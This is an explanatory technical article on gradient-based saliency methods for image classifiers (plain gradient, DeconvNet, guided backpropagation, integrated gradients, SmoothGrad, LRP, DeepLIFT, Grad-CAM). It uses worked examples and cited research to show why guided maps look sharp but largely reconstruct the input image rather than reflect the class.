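# Gradient-based saliency maps and whether their appearance is a reason to trust them

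## How gradient-based saliency maps are computed

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each pixel of an image matters to the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns photographs to classes such as "gazelle" or "school bus". The map is usually the same size as the photograph, and bright spots mark pixels with high scores. Each map is specific to one photograph and one class. Gradient-based methods use calculus to compute the pixel scores, working backwards through the network from the classifier's score for the class. In the simplest method, a single backward pass produces the whole map, and nobody has to mark the image by hand.

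The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017 and work in mostly the same way, but their maps look very different. Some are a scatter of bright dots, and others resemble a pencil drawing of the animal in the photograph. People use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on the right thing. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes a well-known example of why they check, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

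A map is faithful if it marks what the model used, and plausible if it marks what a person expects to see marked. A faithful map for the snow classifier would highlight the snow, which would look wrong to someone who expected the wolf to be marked and who would be misled by a map that outlined it. Because people take these maps as evidence of what a model relies on, *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that plausibility is not enough, and that a map must be tested by changing the image and measuring the model's response.

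### The classifier and its two passes

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three per pixel, so a 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 of them. Researchers designed most of these methods for convolutional networks, a type of classifier that transforms the list in stages. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The sums for one filter form a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Each number then goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A unit is active if its input was positive. Many networks also contain max-pooling layers, which shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

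After several such rounds, the last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods usually start from a class's logit because the class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits.

The forward pass computes the logits from the pixels. The backward pass goes the other way, applying the chain rule at each layer to compute, for every unit, how much the logit would change if that unit's value changed slightly. At a weighted sum, it multiplies the backward signal by the same weights the forward pass used. At a ReLU, it leaves the signal unchanged if the unit was active and sets it to zero if the unit was inactive, because an inactive unit's output stays at zero when its input changes slightly. Training uses these derivatives to adjust the weights, while computing a saliency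 map keeps the weights fixed and continues the backward pass one step further, to the pixels.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They began with a classifier for which the answer is easy, a linear one:

S(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the image, S(x) the score for the class, w a list with one weight per pixel and b a constant. The size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at x₀:

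w = ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x₀

This w is the plain gradient. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted it as showing which pixels need to change least to move the score most, and they expected those pixels to lie on the object. That expectation is about trained networks and does not follow from the derivation.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested the maps on the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, in which a program has to draw a box around the object. For each image, the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency served as samples of the object's colours and the lowest 30% as samples of the background. A standard colour-segmentation program then used these samples to separate the object from the background. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a decent result for a network trained without boxes, and better than the 50.0% error of the same group's fully supervised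 entry the year before. The maps therefore highlight objects well enough to provide a starting point for segmentation, although it is unknown how much of the accuracy came from the segmentation program. The result also concerns only where the object is, and the network may have used other parts of the image to classify it.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe the raw maps as visually noisy and call their match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". Much of the later work is an attempt to clean them up.

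### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had a different question. They wanted to see which pattern in the input had caused a given activation somewhere in the middle of the network. Their method, DeconvNet, begins with an ordinary forward pass, after which the user picks one activation and sets all others in its layer to zero. The remaining signal then travels down through repeated rounds of three operations:

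1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position where the maximum had been. The forward pass has stored these positions, under the name of switches.
2. Rectification sets negative values to zero.
3. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Zeiler and Fergus used the second operation because they wanted their reconstructions to be non-negative, like the feature maps in the forward pass, which have gone through a ReLU. Their reason concerns what a valid reconstruction looks like and has no bearing on how a pixel influences a decision.

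Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet with the gradient operation by operation. DeconvNet's flipped filters and switches handle convolution and max-pooling exactly as the chain rule does, so the two procedures differ only at the ReLU. The true gradient blocks the signal where the unit was inactive in the forward pass, whereas DeconvNet blocks it where the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward activity. DeconvNet's rule is called backward ReLU.

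Zeiler and Fergus checked their visualisations by sliding a grey square over an image and recording how strongly a feature map responded at each position. The response fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the visualisation, which is real evidence that the visualisation belongs to that feature map. But a correct picture of what activates one feature does not by itself explain the classification. In one of the three examples they show, the strongest feature responded to text on a car, while the class score depended most on the wheel. In another, the feature responded to human faces, while the score depended on a dog.

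Guided backpropagation came a year later, as a by-product of work to show that a network can do without max-pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built such a network and wanted to visualise what it had learned. A network without max-pooling has no switches, and DeconvNet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers, so they applied both masks at once. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the rules in one notation. In a simplified form of it, y is the number that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, R is the signal that reaches the ReLU from above in the backward pass, and T is the signal that the ReLU passes down.

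- Plain gradient: T = R if y > 0, otherwise 0.
- DeconvNet: T = R if R > 0, otherwise 0.
- Guided backpropagation: T = R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0.

Springenberg and colleagues state that their purpose was to visualise the concepts that higher layers had learned and the part of an image that most activates a given neuron. The extra mask stops negative signals, which come from units that lower the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues also note in a figure caption that neither DeconvNet nor their method computes a true gradient. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that a method that discards negative signals can fail to highlight inputs that count against the output.

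Springenberg and colleagues supported their maps with side-by-side pictures. To give DeconvNet a fair chance, they added max-pooling to their network after training, so that it had the switches DeconvNet uses. They then showed maps from plain backpropagation, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation for the last convolutional layer and for the layer just before the softmax. Because adding pooling after training might have hurt DeconvNet, they repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, a reference network trained with pooling. The figures for the last convolutional layer and for CaffeNet show four images each. They report a "striking difference in image quality" and cleaner, sharper visualisations, but they did not measure the difference or run a test like Zeiler and Fergus's grey square. All the numbers in the paper concern classification error. The pictures were perhaps enough for a short section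 on looking at features, but the method was later used to explain why a network chose a class, and the paper's only support for that use is how the maps look.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The effect of the three rules is easiest to see with numbers. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and a network with three hidden units and no constant terms. The first unit computes x₁ − x₂, the second x₁ + x₂ and the third x₂ − x₁. That gives 1, 3 and −1, and after the ReLU 1, 3 and 0. The logit for class A weighs these three values with 4, −1 and 3:

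S = 4·1 − 1·3 + 3·0 = 1

In the backward pass, the three hidden units receive the output weights, (4, −1, 3). Each rule sets some of these entries to zero, and each remaining entry multiplies the pixel weights of its unit.

Computing the true gradient sets the third entry to zero because the third unit was inactive. This leaves 4·(1, −1) − 1·(1, 1) = (3, −5). As a check, raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 raises the logit from 1 to 1.3, which matches a derivative of 3.

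DeconvNet sets the second entry to zero because it is negative, and keeps the third. The map is 4·(1, −1) + 3·(−1, 1) = (1, −1). The third unit's output was zero, so it contributed nothing to the logit, but it still affects the map.

Guided backpropagation zeroes the gradient at the second and third units, so only the first contributes, and the map is 4·(1, −1) = (4, −4). The map therefore leaves out the effect of the second unit, which had the largest activation of the three and lowered the logit by 3.

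A second class, B, has output weights (1, −3, 2). The image and hidden units are the same, so the logit is 1·1 − 3·3 + 2·0 = −8, and the network gives class B a very low score. The same crossing-out produces the right-hand column.

| Method | Map for class A (logit 1) | Map for class B (logit −8) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (3, −5) | (−2, −4) |
| DeconvNet | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (4, −4) | (1, −1) |

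The plain gradient differs between the two classes, since brightening the first pixel raises the score of class A and lowers the score of class B. Under guided backpropagation, the map for B is the map for A divided by four, and because software rescales every map before drawing it, the two pictures are identical. Only the first unit passes both masks for either class, so the choice of class affects only the strength of the signal. For class B, DeconvNet returns its map for class A with the signs reversed.

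These weights make the coincidence exact, but a real network, in which thousands of units pass the masks, could behave better. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, with a photograph of a tabby cat. The plain gradient changed greatly from class to class, while the maps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. Nie and colleagues also proved that, in networks with random weights, guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image.

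### Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

Other methods leave the chain rule intact and process its results. The simplest multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel:

gradient times input = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

For class A in the example, this gives (2·3, 1·(−5)) = (6, −5), which sums to 1, the logit. For class B it gives (−4, −4), which sums to −8. Each score is now an input's share of the output, positive if it counts for the class and negative if it counts against it. The shares add up exactly to the logit because this network has no constant terms, which would otherwise account for part of it. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, justify the product as a first-order estimate of how much the pixel contributes to the score, compared with an input of zero. They found that it considerably improved the look of the maps.

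Smilkov and colleagues are more wary of multiplying the gradient by the image. The resulting map does look simpler and sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. A pixel with value zero is also always dark in the map. If black has the value zero, a black ball on a white background will be dark in the map even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

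A deeper trouble affects the plain gradient and the product alike. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network of one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but all of the rise happens before x reaches 1, and beyond that the function is flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, and so x gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their method, integrated gradients, collects derivatives along the whole way. The user chooses a baseline x′, for images usually a black one, and the method adds up the gradients on the straight line from the baseline to the image:

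IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the one-input example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the input its full credit of 1. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each an ordinary gradient computation, without changing the network.

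Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms because they had found no experiment that could distinguish errors in the explanation from errors in the model. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the image and the baseline differ in only one input and the network's output differs between them, that input gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation all violate it. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires that any two networks that compute the same function get the same map. Integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, as well as completeness, which means that the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′).

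The choice of baseline affects the map. In the two-pixel network, a black baseline (0, 0) gives the same map for class A as gradient times input, (6, −5), because the same units stay active along the entire path. A uniform grey baseline (1, 1) gives (3, 0). The second pixel already has its final value at this baseline, so its attribution is 0, and the first pixel receives the logit's full rise of 3, from −2 to 1. Both maps are complete, and each is correct for its own comparison, the first with a black image and the second with a grey one.

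SmoothGrad addresses the noise. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that it comes from meaningless small-scale jumps in the derivatives, which one should expect in a network of ReLUs. They followed the derivative for a single pixel while changing an image so slightly that no person could see the difference. It fluctuated strongly, though the classification stayed correct throughout. Their method therefore replaces the gradient at one point with a local average. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image n times and averages the n maps:

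SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the map produced by the underlying method, most often the plain gradient. In the two-pixel network, M for class A is (3, −5) when x₁ exceeds x₂ and jumps to (−4, 2) when x₂ is larger. If x₂ were larger in a quarter of the noisy copies, SmoothGrad would give (1.25, −3.25). This average describes the neighbourhood of the image more than the image itself, and whether it cleans the map or blurs it depends on whether the jumps are meaningful.

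Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values for Inception v3, the ImageNet network they used, and report little visible change beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings and judged the method by eye. Because no correct map was known, they checked whether the highlights sat on the object and whether they moved when the class changed. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps, but it often failed on plain backgrounds and was the worst at separating two classes in one image.

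*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* (2017) offers its explanation of the noise in saliency maps as a conjecture and allows that adding random noise might sharpen the maps for some other reason. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which applies SmoothGrad with similar settings to maps of training images, still calls it uncertain whether the noise in the maps reflects features of the model or a limitation of the method.

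### Two close relatives

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT also send a signal from the output to the pixels, but they divide a quantity among the units, while gradient methods send a derivative. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to decompose a classification into contributions of single pixels. LRP follows the conservation principle, stated in *What is relevant in a text document?*, that the relevance in each layer sums to the score of the class. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to what each contributed to its input, measured as activation times weight. Shrikumar and colleagues wrote out this rule for two successive layers in *Not Just A Black Box* and found that the intermediate activations cancel,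 leaving gradient times input. This holds for piecewise linear networks if the denominators include the constant terms and omit the small number ε that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

DeepLIFT compares the network's state on the image with its state on a reference input, which plays the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients. At each ReLU it replaces the derivative with a ratio of finite differences, Δoutput/Δinput, and it propagates these ratios back to the input with its own chain rule. The scores sum to the difference in output, and the ratio can be nonzero even where the derivative is zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes DeepLIFT as a one-step approximation of integrated gradients, since the ratio is the average derivative of the ReLU between reference and input. It also proves that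 LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no bias terms and its activation functions pass through zero. DeepLIFT is faster than integrated gradients, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that ratios of this kind do not obey the ordinary chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function can get different maps.

In the two-pixel example, all of these methods give (6, −5) when the reference or baseline is zero. So when several of them produce the same picture for a simple network, they are doing the same calculation.

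### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues proposed in 2016, stops the backward pass early. Its map comes from the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps are coarse but respond to whole parts of objects. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) explains, this layer should offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. The method takes the derivatives of the logit with respect to all positions in a feature map Aᵏ and averages them into a single weight αₖ. Then it adds up the weighted feature maps and drops the negative part:

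Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Activity in a feature map with a large positive weight raises the class score, and the heatmap is bright where such feature maps are active. In VGG-16 the heatmap is a 14 by 14 grid, and stretching it to the size of the photograph produces the soft blobs that viewers see. The ReLU in the formula acts once, on the finished heatmap, and is unrelated to the ReLU that DeconvNet uses in its backward pass.

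Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which only works if the network averages its last feature maps and feeds them directly into the softmax. The longer *Grad-CAM* paper (2016) derives CAM as a special case and concludes that Grad-CAM can be used without changing or retraining the network.

Grad-CAM's blob shows roughly where the evidence for a class is, but little else. Guided Grad-CAM therefore multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The stated aim is to combine the class-specificity of Grad-CAM with the high resolution of guided backpropagation, and the product does change with the class. But only the choice of region comes from Grad-CAM. The whiskers and outlines within the region come from guided backpropagation, so they carry no more information about the class than they did before the multiplication.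 In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar and colleagues make the related objection that the product, like guided backpropagation, fails to show evidence against the class.

### From numbers to a picture

Every method produces a list of numbers, and someone has to decide how to colour them. Smilkov and colleagues found that this choice is surprisingly delicate and greatly affects the impression the map makes.

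The first decision is whether to keep the gradient's sign. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values, and Smilkov and colleagues agree that this gives clearer pictures on ImageNet photographs. They say this is because the sign there depends on context. A dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient, while a bright ball on a dark background has a positive one. On handwritten digits, which are always white on black, a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class, so the sign is worth keeping. In the two-pixel network, the plain gradients for classes A and B were (3, −5) and (−2, −4). After taking absolute values and scaling the largest to 1, a program would draw (0.6, 1) and (0.5, 1), which are nearly the same two shades of grey, so most of the difference between the classes would be lost.

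A colour photograph has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel, but the map needs one number. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value of the three, while Shrikumar and colleagues summed over the channels in *Not Just A Black Box*. For a pixel with derivatives 3, −3 and 0, the largest absolute value is 3, but the sum of the signed values is 0. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, so the maps they showed were already mildly smoothed.

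The next step is to clip the highest values. A few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest, and if the largest gradient sets the scale, the map may turn out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, which gives about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 map the same full brightness, however much their gradients differ. Most people would call the clipped map a better picture, but it no longer shows that a handful of pixels had far larger gradients than the rest.

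Most software rescales each map to the range from 0 to 1, so a map of tiny values looks as bright as a map of large ones. This rescaling turned the guided backpropagation maps (4, −4) and (1, −1) into the same picture. A viewer can still compare the patterns in two rescaled maps, but not the overall strength of their signals.

The last step is to assign colours to the scores. Ayyar and colleagues overlay the photograph with a "jet" scale, which runs from blue for the lowest score through yellow-green to red for the highest, and they call it one of the more popular choices. This scale gives middling scores a vivid colour of their own, so viewers may see boundaries where the scores rise evenly. The photograph's contours also show through the overlay, and viewers can easily mistake them for part of the map. When the sign of the scores matters, a diverging scale, which uses different colours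 on either side of zero, is better. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, centres its LRP maps on zero and shows evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue.

These steps don't change what the method computed, but they can make two maps of the same numbers look different. A comparison between methods is therefore worth little unless both methods' maps were processed the same way.

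### Vision transformers

All the methods so far were developed on convolutional networks with many ReLUs. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. They combine information across patches through attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes separately for each image. Their activation function is usually the GELU, t × Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner, except that below zero its output is slightly negative and its slope is small but not zero.

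A transformer is differentiable from end to end, so the methods that use only true derivatives (the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) keep the same formulas. Gu and colleagues (July 2026) use the plain gradient and a version of integrated gradients as baselines in tests on three classifiers, including CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with captions. They mention guided backpropagation and DeconvNet in their survey of earlier work but do not list them as baselines.

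Those two methods do not transfer to models with GELUs because their rules depend on whether a unit is on or off, and a GELU has no such states. One could still block negative signals and multiply by the slope of the GELU, which is what the general formula of Nie and colleagues would give with a GELU in place of the ReLU. But that would be a new method, and the existing analysis does not cover it because it assumes ReLUs and local filters. Software that implements guided backpropagation by overriding the ReLU layers finds none in such a model, and unless it stops with an error, it returns the plain gradient labeled as guided backpropagation.

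Grad-CAM needs feature maps laid out in space. A vision transformer's patches form a grid, 16 by 16 for ViT-L/14 on a 224-by-224-pixel image, so a user can arrange the patch representations in that grid and apply the formula. However, it is unclear which layer to use, and whether a patch's representation still corresponds to that patch after many attention layers have mixed information between patches. These problems did not arise in the convolutional version. Guided Grad-CAM has them too, as well as the difficulty with guided backpropagation.

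The equivalences are weaker for LRP and DeepLIFT. The proof that LRP equals gradient times input requires ReLUs. With a GELU, LRP's proportional rule uses the ratio of output to input, Φ(t), while gradient times input uses the derivative, which is Φ(t) plus another term. Attention also multiplies computed quantities together, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* reports that DeepLIFT failed to give meaningful results on recurrent networks with similar multiplications.

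A saliency formula can apply to a model and still produce an unfaithful map. Gu and colleagues object that gradient maps in general do not measure how the output responds to image regions. They are even more sceptical of gradient maps for multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Those answers depend on how image and text interact, and Gu and colleagues consider gradients through the visual part of the model an unreliable guide to what caused them.

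## The mathematics of why guided backpropagation looks sharp

Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in the backward ReLU, which turns a scatter of dots into a clean drawing of the object. The backward ReLU also makes the maps for different classes nearly identical, as in the two-pixel network above. Both effects occur because, with the negative values gone, the backward pass mostly adds up patterns that the filters detected in the photograph, and so reproduces parts of it.

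### An early observation

*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) compared eight ways of running a convolutional network backwards, combining four treatments of the ReLU with two of max-pooling. Only the versions with a backward ReLU recovered the edges of the object. The stored max-pooling positions mattered less, since putting each value back at the centre of its pooling window instead made the pictures slightly less clear but preserved their structure. Applying the forward and backward masks together, as guided backpropagation does, produced the crispest pictures.

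Mahendran and Vedaldi then checked how much the picture depends on the neuron under study. Besides the choice of neuron, the backward pass uses a record of which units were active and which positions won the max-pooling in the forward pass. They kept this record fixed and changed the neuron, trying the most active one, another at random, and a random positive mixture of all of them. The pictures barely changed, particularly for the deepest layers, so the record determines most of what a viewer sees.

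Mahendran and Vedaldi also report that the plain gradient changes little from class to class, whereas Nie and colleagues later saw it change greatly. Both may be right, because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared a few pictures by eye, and a fuzzy bright region can stay in place while the pixel values inside it change. With a standard segmentation program, the maps' bright regions separated foreground objects from the background almost as well as the best published methods, but choosing an object's class did not make the maps single it out.

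### Averaging over random filters

Nie and colleagues explained these observations in 2018 by calculating the maps of a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about any class, so a recognisable picture in its map can only come from the photograph and the architecture. Their network has an input, one convolutional layer with N filters and a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. Let qⱼ be the j-th patch, the small square of the image that the filters cover at position j. Let wᵢ be the i-th filter, and vᵢⱼ the weight that connects this filter at this position to the logit of the chosen class:

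S = Σⱼ Σᵢ vᵢⱼ × ReLU(wᵢ · qⱼ)

Every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. A filter fires on a patch if wᵢ · qⱼ is positive. In the backward pass, each patch receives a weighted sum of the filters that fired on it:

mⱼ = Σᵢ h(vᵢⱼ) × wᵢ, over the filters that fired on qⱼ

For the plain gradient, h(v) = v. For guided backpropagation, the backward ReLU makes h(v) = max(v, 0). Putting each mⱼ back in its place and adding the values where patches overlap gives the finished map.

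With many filters, the sum is close to N times the average of a single term, counting inactive filters as zero. The output weights are independent of the filters, so this average is the product of two simpler averages.

The average of h(v) under guided backpropagation is easy to compute. Negative draws count as zero, and the positive ones contribute

∫₀^∞ v × e^(−v²/2c²) / (c√(2π)) dv = c/√(2π) ≈ 0.4c

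For the average filter, split w into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it: w = t × q/|q| + r. Here |q| is the length of the patch as a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of its squares. The product w · q equals t × |q|, so t alone decides whether the filter fires. The remainder r is independent of t and points in any direction as often as in the opposite one, so it averages to zero. The number t is normal with standard deviation c and counts only when it is positive, which gives the same integral as before. The average filter is therefore c/√(2π) × q/|q|, and for guided backpropagation

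average of mⱼ = N × c²/(2π) × qⱼ/|qⱼ|

This is the patch itself, up to its length. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the class.

For the plain gradient, the average of v is zero, so the product is also zero. Only the random deviation from the average remains, and it grows with √N, while the sum in guided backpropagation grows with N. Nie and colleagues describe the resulting map as Gaussian noise. That noise is correct for this network because it shows how a random logit actually responds to each pixel.

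A patch of two pixels, (2, 1), and eight filters of length 1 that point in directions 45 degrees apart are enough to show the effect. Four of the filters fire: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (0.7, −0.7). If class A weights these four with 1, −1, 1 and −1, and class B with the opposite signs, the plain gradient is (−0.4, 1) for A and (0.4, −1) for B, both almost at right angles to the patch. Guided backpropagation gives (1, 1) for A and (1.4, 0) for B, which point 45 and 0 degrees above the horizontal, while the patch points 27 degrees above it. Both maps therefore point roughly in the patch's direction, although they are built from entirely different filters. With hundreds of filters, the remaining difference averages out.

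The missing length matters when the patches are combined. Patches (2, 1) and (20, 10) both contribute a multiple of (0.89, 0.45), with the same average strength. Nie and colleagues conclude that the whole map approximates the image by assuming that all patches have the same length and ignoring the border. In a real photograph the lengths differ, and the calculation gives each pixel multiplied by the sum of 1/|q| over the patches q that contain it. This strengthens faint areas relative to strong ones. Viewers still recognise the picture, but its relative brightness does not reliably show the brightness of the photograph, let alone importance.

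### Filter size, max-pooling and depth

The number of filters needed depends on their size. Nie and colleagues use a bound in which this number grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of values in a filter and ε is the permitted error in the average filter. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours has 27 values, so for an error of 0.1 the formula gives 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters. Because the bound leaves out other factors, Nie and colleagues state only an order of magnitude, 10³. An error of 0.1 is also loose, since it is a quarter of the average filter's length, which is 0.4 if c is 1. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit is a filter as large as the image, so for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph the same formula gives about 15 million filters.

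The experiments agree qualitatively with the mathematics. With a photograph of a tabby cat and 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture, while the plain gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. When Nie and colleagues shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and raised the number of hidden units to 70,000, the picture was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

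They correctly attribute the difference to local connections, but the small size of the filters can't be the whole reason. The fully connected network had almost six hidden units for every number in its input, while the convolutional one had fewer than half as many filters as numbers in a patch. The overlap between patches probably made up for the small number of filters. The filters moved two pixels at a time, so each pixel lay in about twelve patches. Each patch had its own output weights, so much of the noise cancelled when the map added up the patches' contributions.

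DeconvNet needs max-pooling to recover the image. Its backward ReLU makes the output weights non-negative, but DeconvNet also includes the filters that did not fire, and the average over all random filters is zero. With max-pooling, an inactive filter's zero output is seldom the maximum in its window, so passing the signal back only through the stored positions of the maxima largely excludes inactive filters, as the missing forward mask would. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to the random network, DeconvNet's noise turned into a recognisable cat, and the maps from the other two methods did not change. Pooling is an imperfect substitute for the mask because it keeps one position per window, even when several are active or none are. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

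The result changes little with depth. In a deep random network, the signal backpropagated to the first convolutional layer takes the place of the output weights v, and Nie and colleagues argue that this signal is also approximately normal with mean zero and independent entries. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the cat in fine detail, while the plain gradient again gave noise.

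The argument about depth has a gap, which *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) points out and partly closes. The averaging that recovers a patch also takes place in the higher layers, where it pulls the signal towards the activations of the layer below, so the signal is no longer independent of them. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for a layer whose filters have equal length and are at right angles to each other, a signal in line with the activations gives a map at least as close to the image as an independent signal does. They measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between map and image, and in VGG-16 it rose as they applied the guided rule to more layers, starting from the top.

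Zheng and colleagues also show that the weights need not be normally distributed, as long as they favour no direction. In their tests, weights drawn evenly from a ring, which favour no direction, recovered the image about as well as normally distributed ones, while weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1 did significantly worse.

### Edges from a single convolution

A redrawn photograph would contain flat areas as well as outlines, but the guided maps of trained networks look like pencil drawings. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, derived one source of outlines from a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU, and an output that adds up all positions of a greyscale image:

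l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 where the filter fired and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel affects the nine positions at which the filter covers it, so the chain rule gives

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ × wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

The gradient depends only on which of the nine surrounding positions fired, since the pixel's value does not appear on the right side of the equation. It can therefore take at most 2⁹ = 512 values. Across a uniform area the filter fires everywhere or nowhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge some positions fire and others don't, so the gradient changes.

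For example, suppose a row of pixels has the values 1 1 1 1 5 5 5 5, with the end values continuing on both sides, and a filter subtracts twice each pixel's left-hand neighbour from its right-hand neighbour. In the flat parts the result is −1 or −5, which the ReLU sets to zero. At the two pixels next to the step the result is 5 − 2 = 3, which the ReLU passes through. The gradient of the summed outputs with respect to the row is 0 0 −2 −2 1 1 0 0. The map is nonzero only around the step, even though the network is untrained and the filter is arbitrary.

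In this network, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation are the same because the output gives every position a weight of 1, so the backward signal has no negative values for the backward ReLU to remove. In the random network of Nie and colleagues, the output weights have random signs, which scramble the outlines in the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the convolutional structure is responsible for the edge detection, but say only that the same may hold for many layers.

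Guided backpropagation in a trained network does more than detect edges. Nie and colleagues compared its maps with the output of a filter that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it. The two looked very similar, but the filter marked changes in brightness throughout the photograph, while guided backpropagation left out some of the background.

### What carries over to trained networks

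One part of the argument holds for any weights. A filter without a constant term fires only if w · q is positive. Guided backpropagation adds up fired filters with non-negative weights, so the sum also has a non-negative product with the patch:

mⱼ · qⱼ = Σᵢ max(vᵢⱼ, 0) × (wᵢ · qⱼ) ≥ 0

The contribution to the map can therefore never point away from the patch, regardless of the class or what the network has learned. The plain gradient can, because its weights can be negative. Zheng and colleagues prove a related result for every layer, that removing the negative signals raises the product between the signal and the activations. But an angle of at most 90 degrees is a weak constraint on a list of 27 numbers. Trained filters don't point in all directions, so they can't fully recover the image.

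According to Nie and colleagues, trained networks produce outlines because their first-layer filters respond mainly to edges. A flat patch excites few of these filters and leaves a gap in the map. Higher layers filter out more patches. Nie and colleagues confirmed this by loading the trained weights of VGG-16 only up to a chosen layer and leaving the later layers random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the photograph disappeared from the map. Loading trained weights into the fully connected layers as well made almost no further difference, even though these layers produce the logits.

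In another experiment, every layer had its trained weights except one, which had random weights. When the random layer was the first, the map was blurry. When it was in the middle of the network, the map was clean but full of background. When it was near the end of the convolutional part, the map was clean and the background was gone. The early layers thus have the greatest effect on how the map looks.

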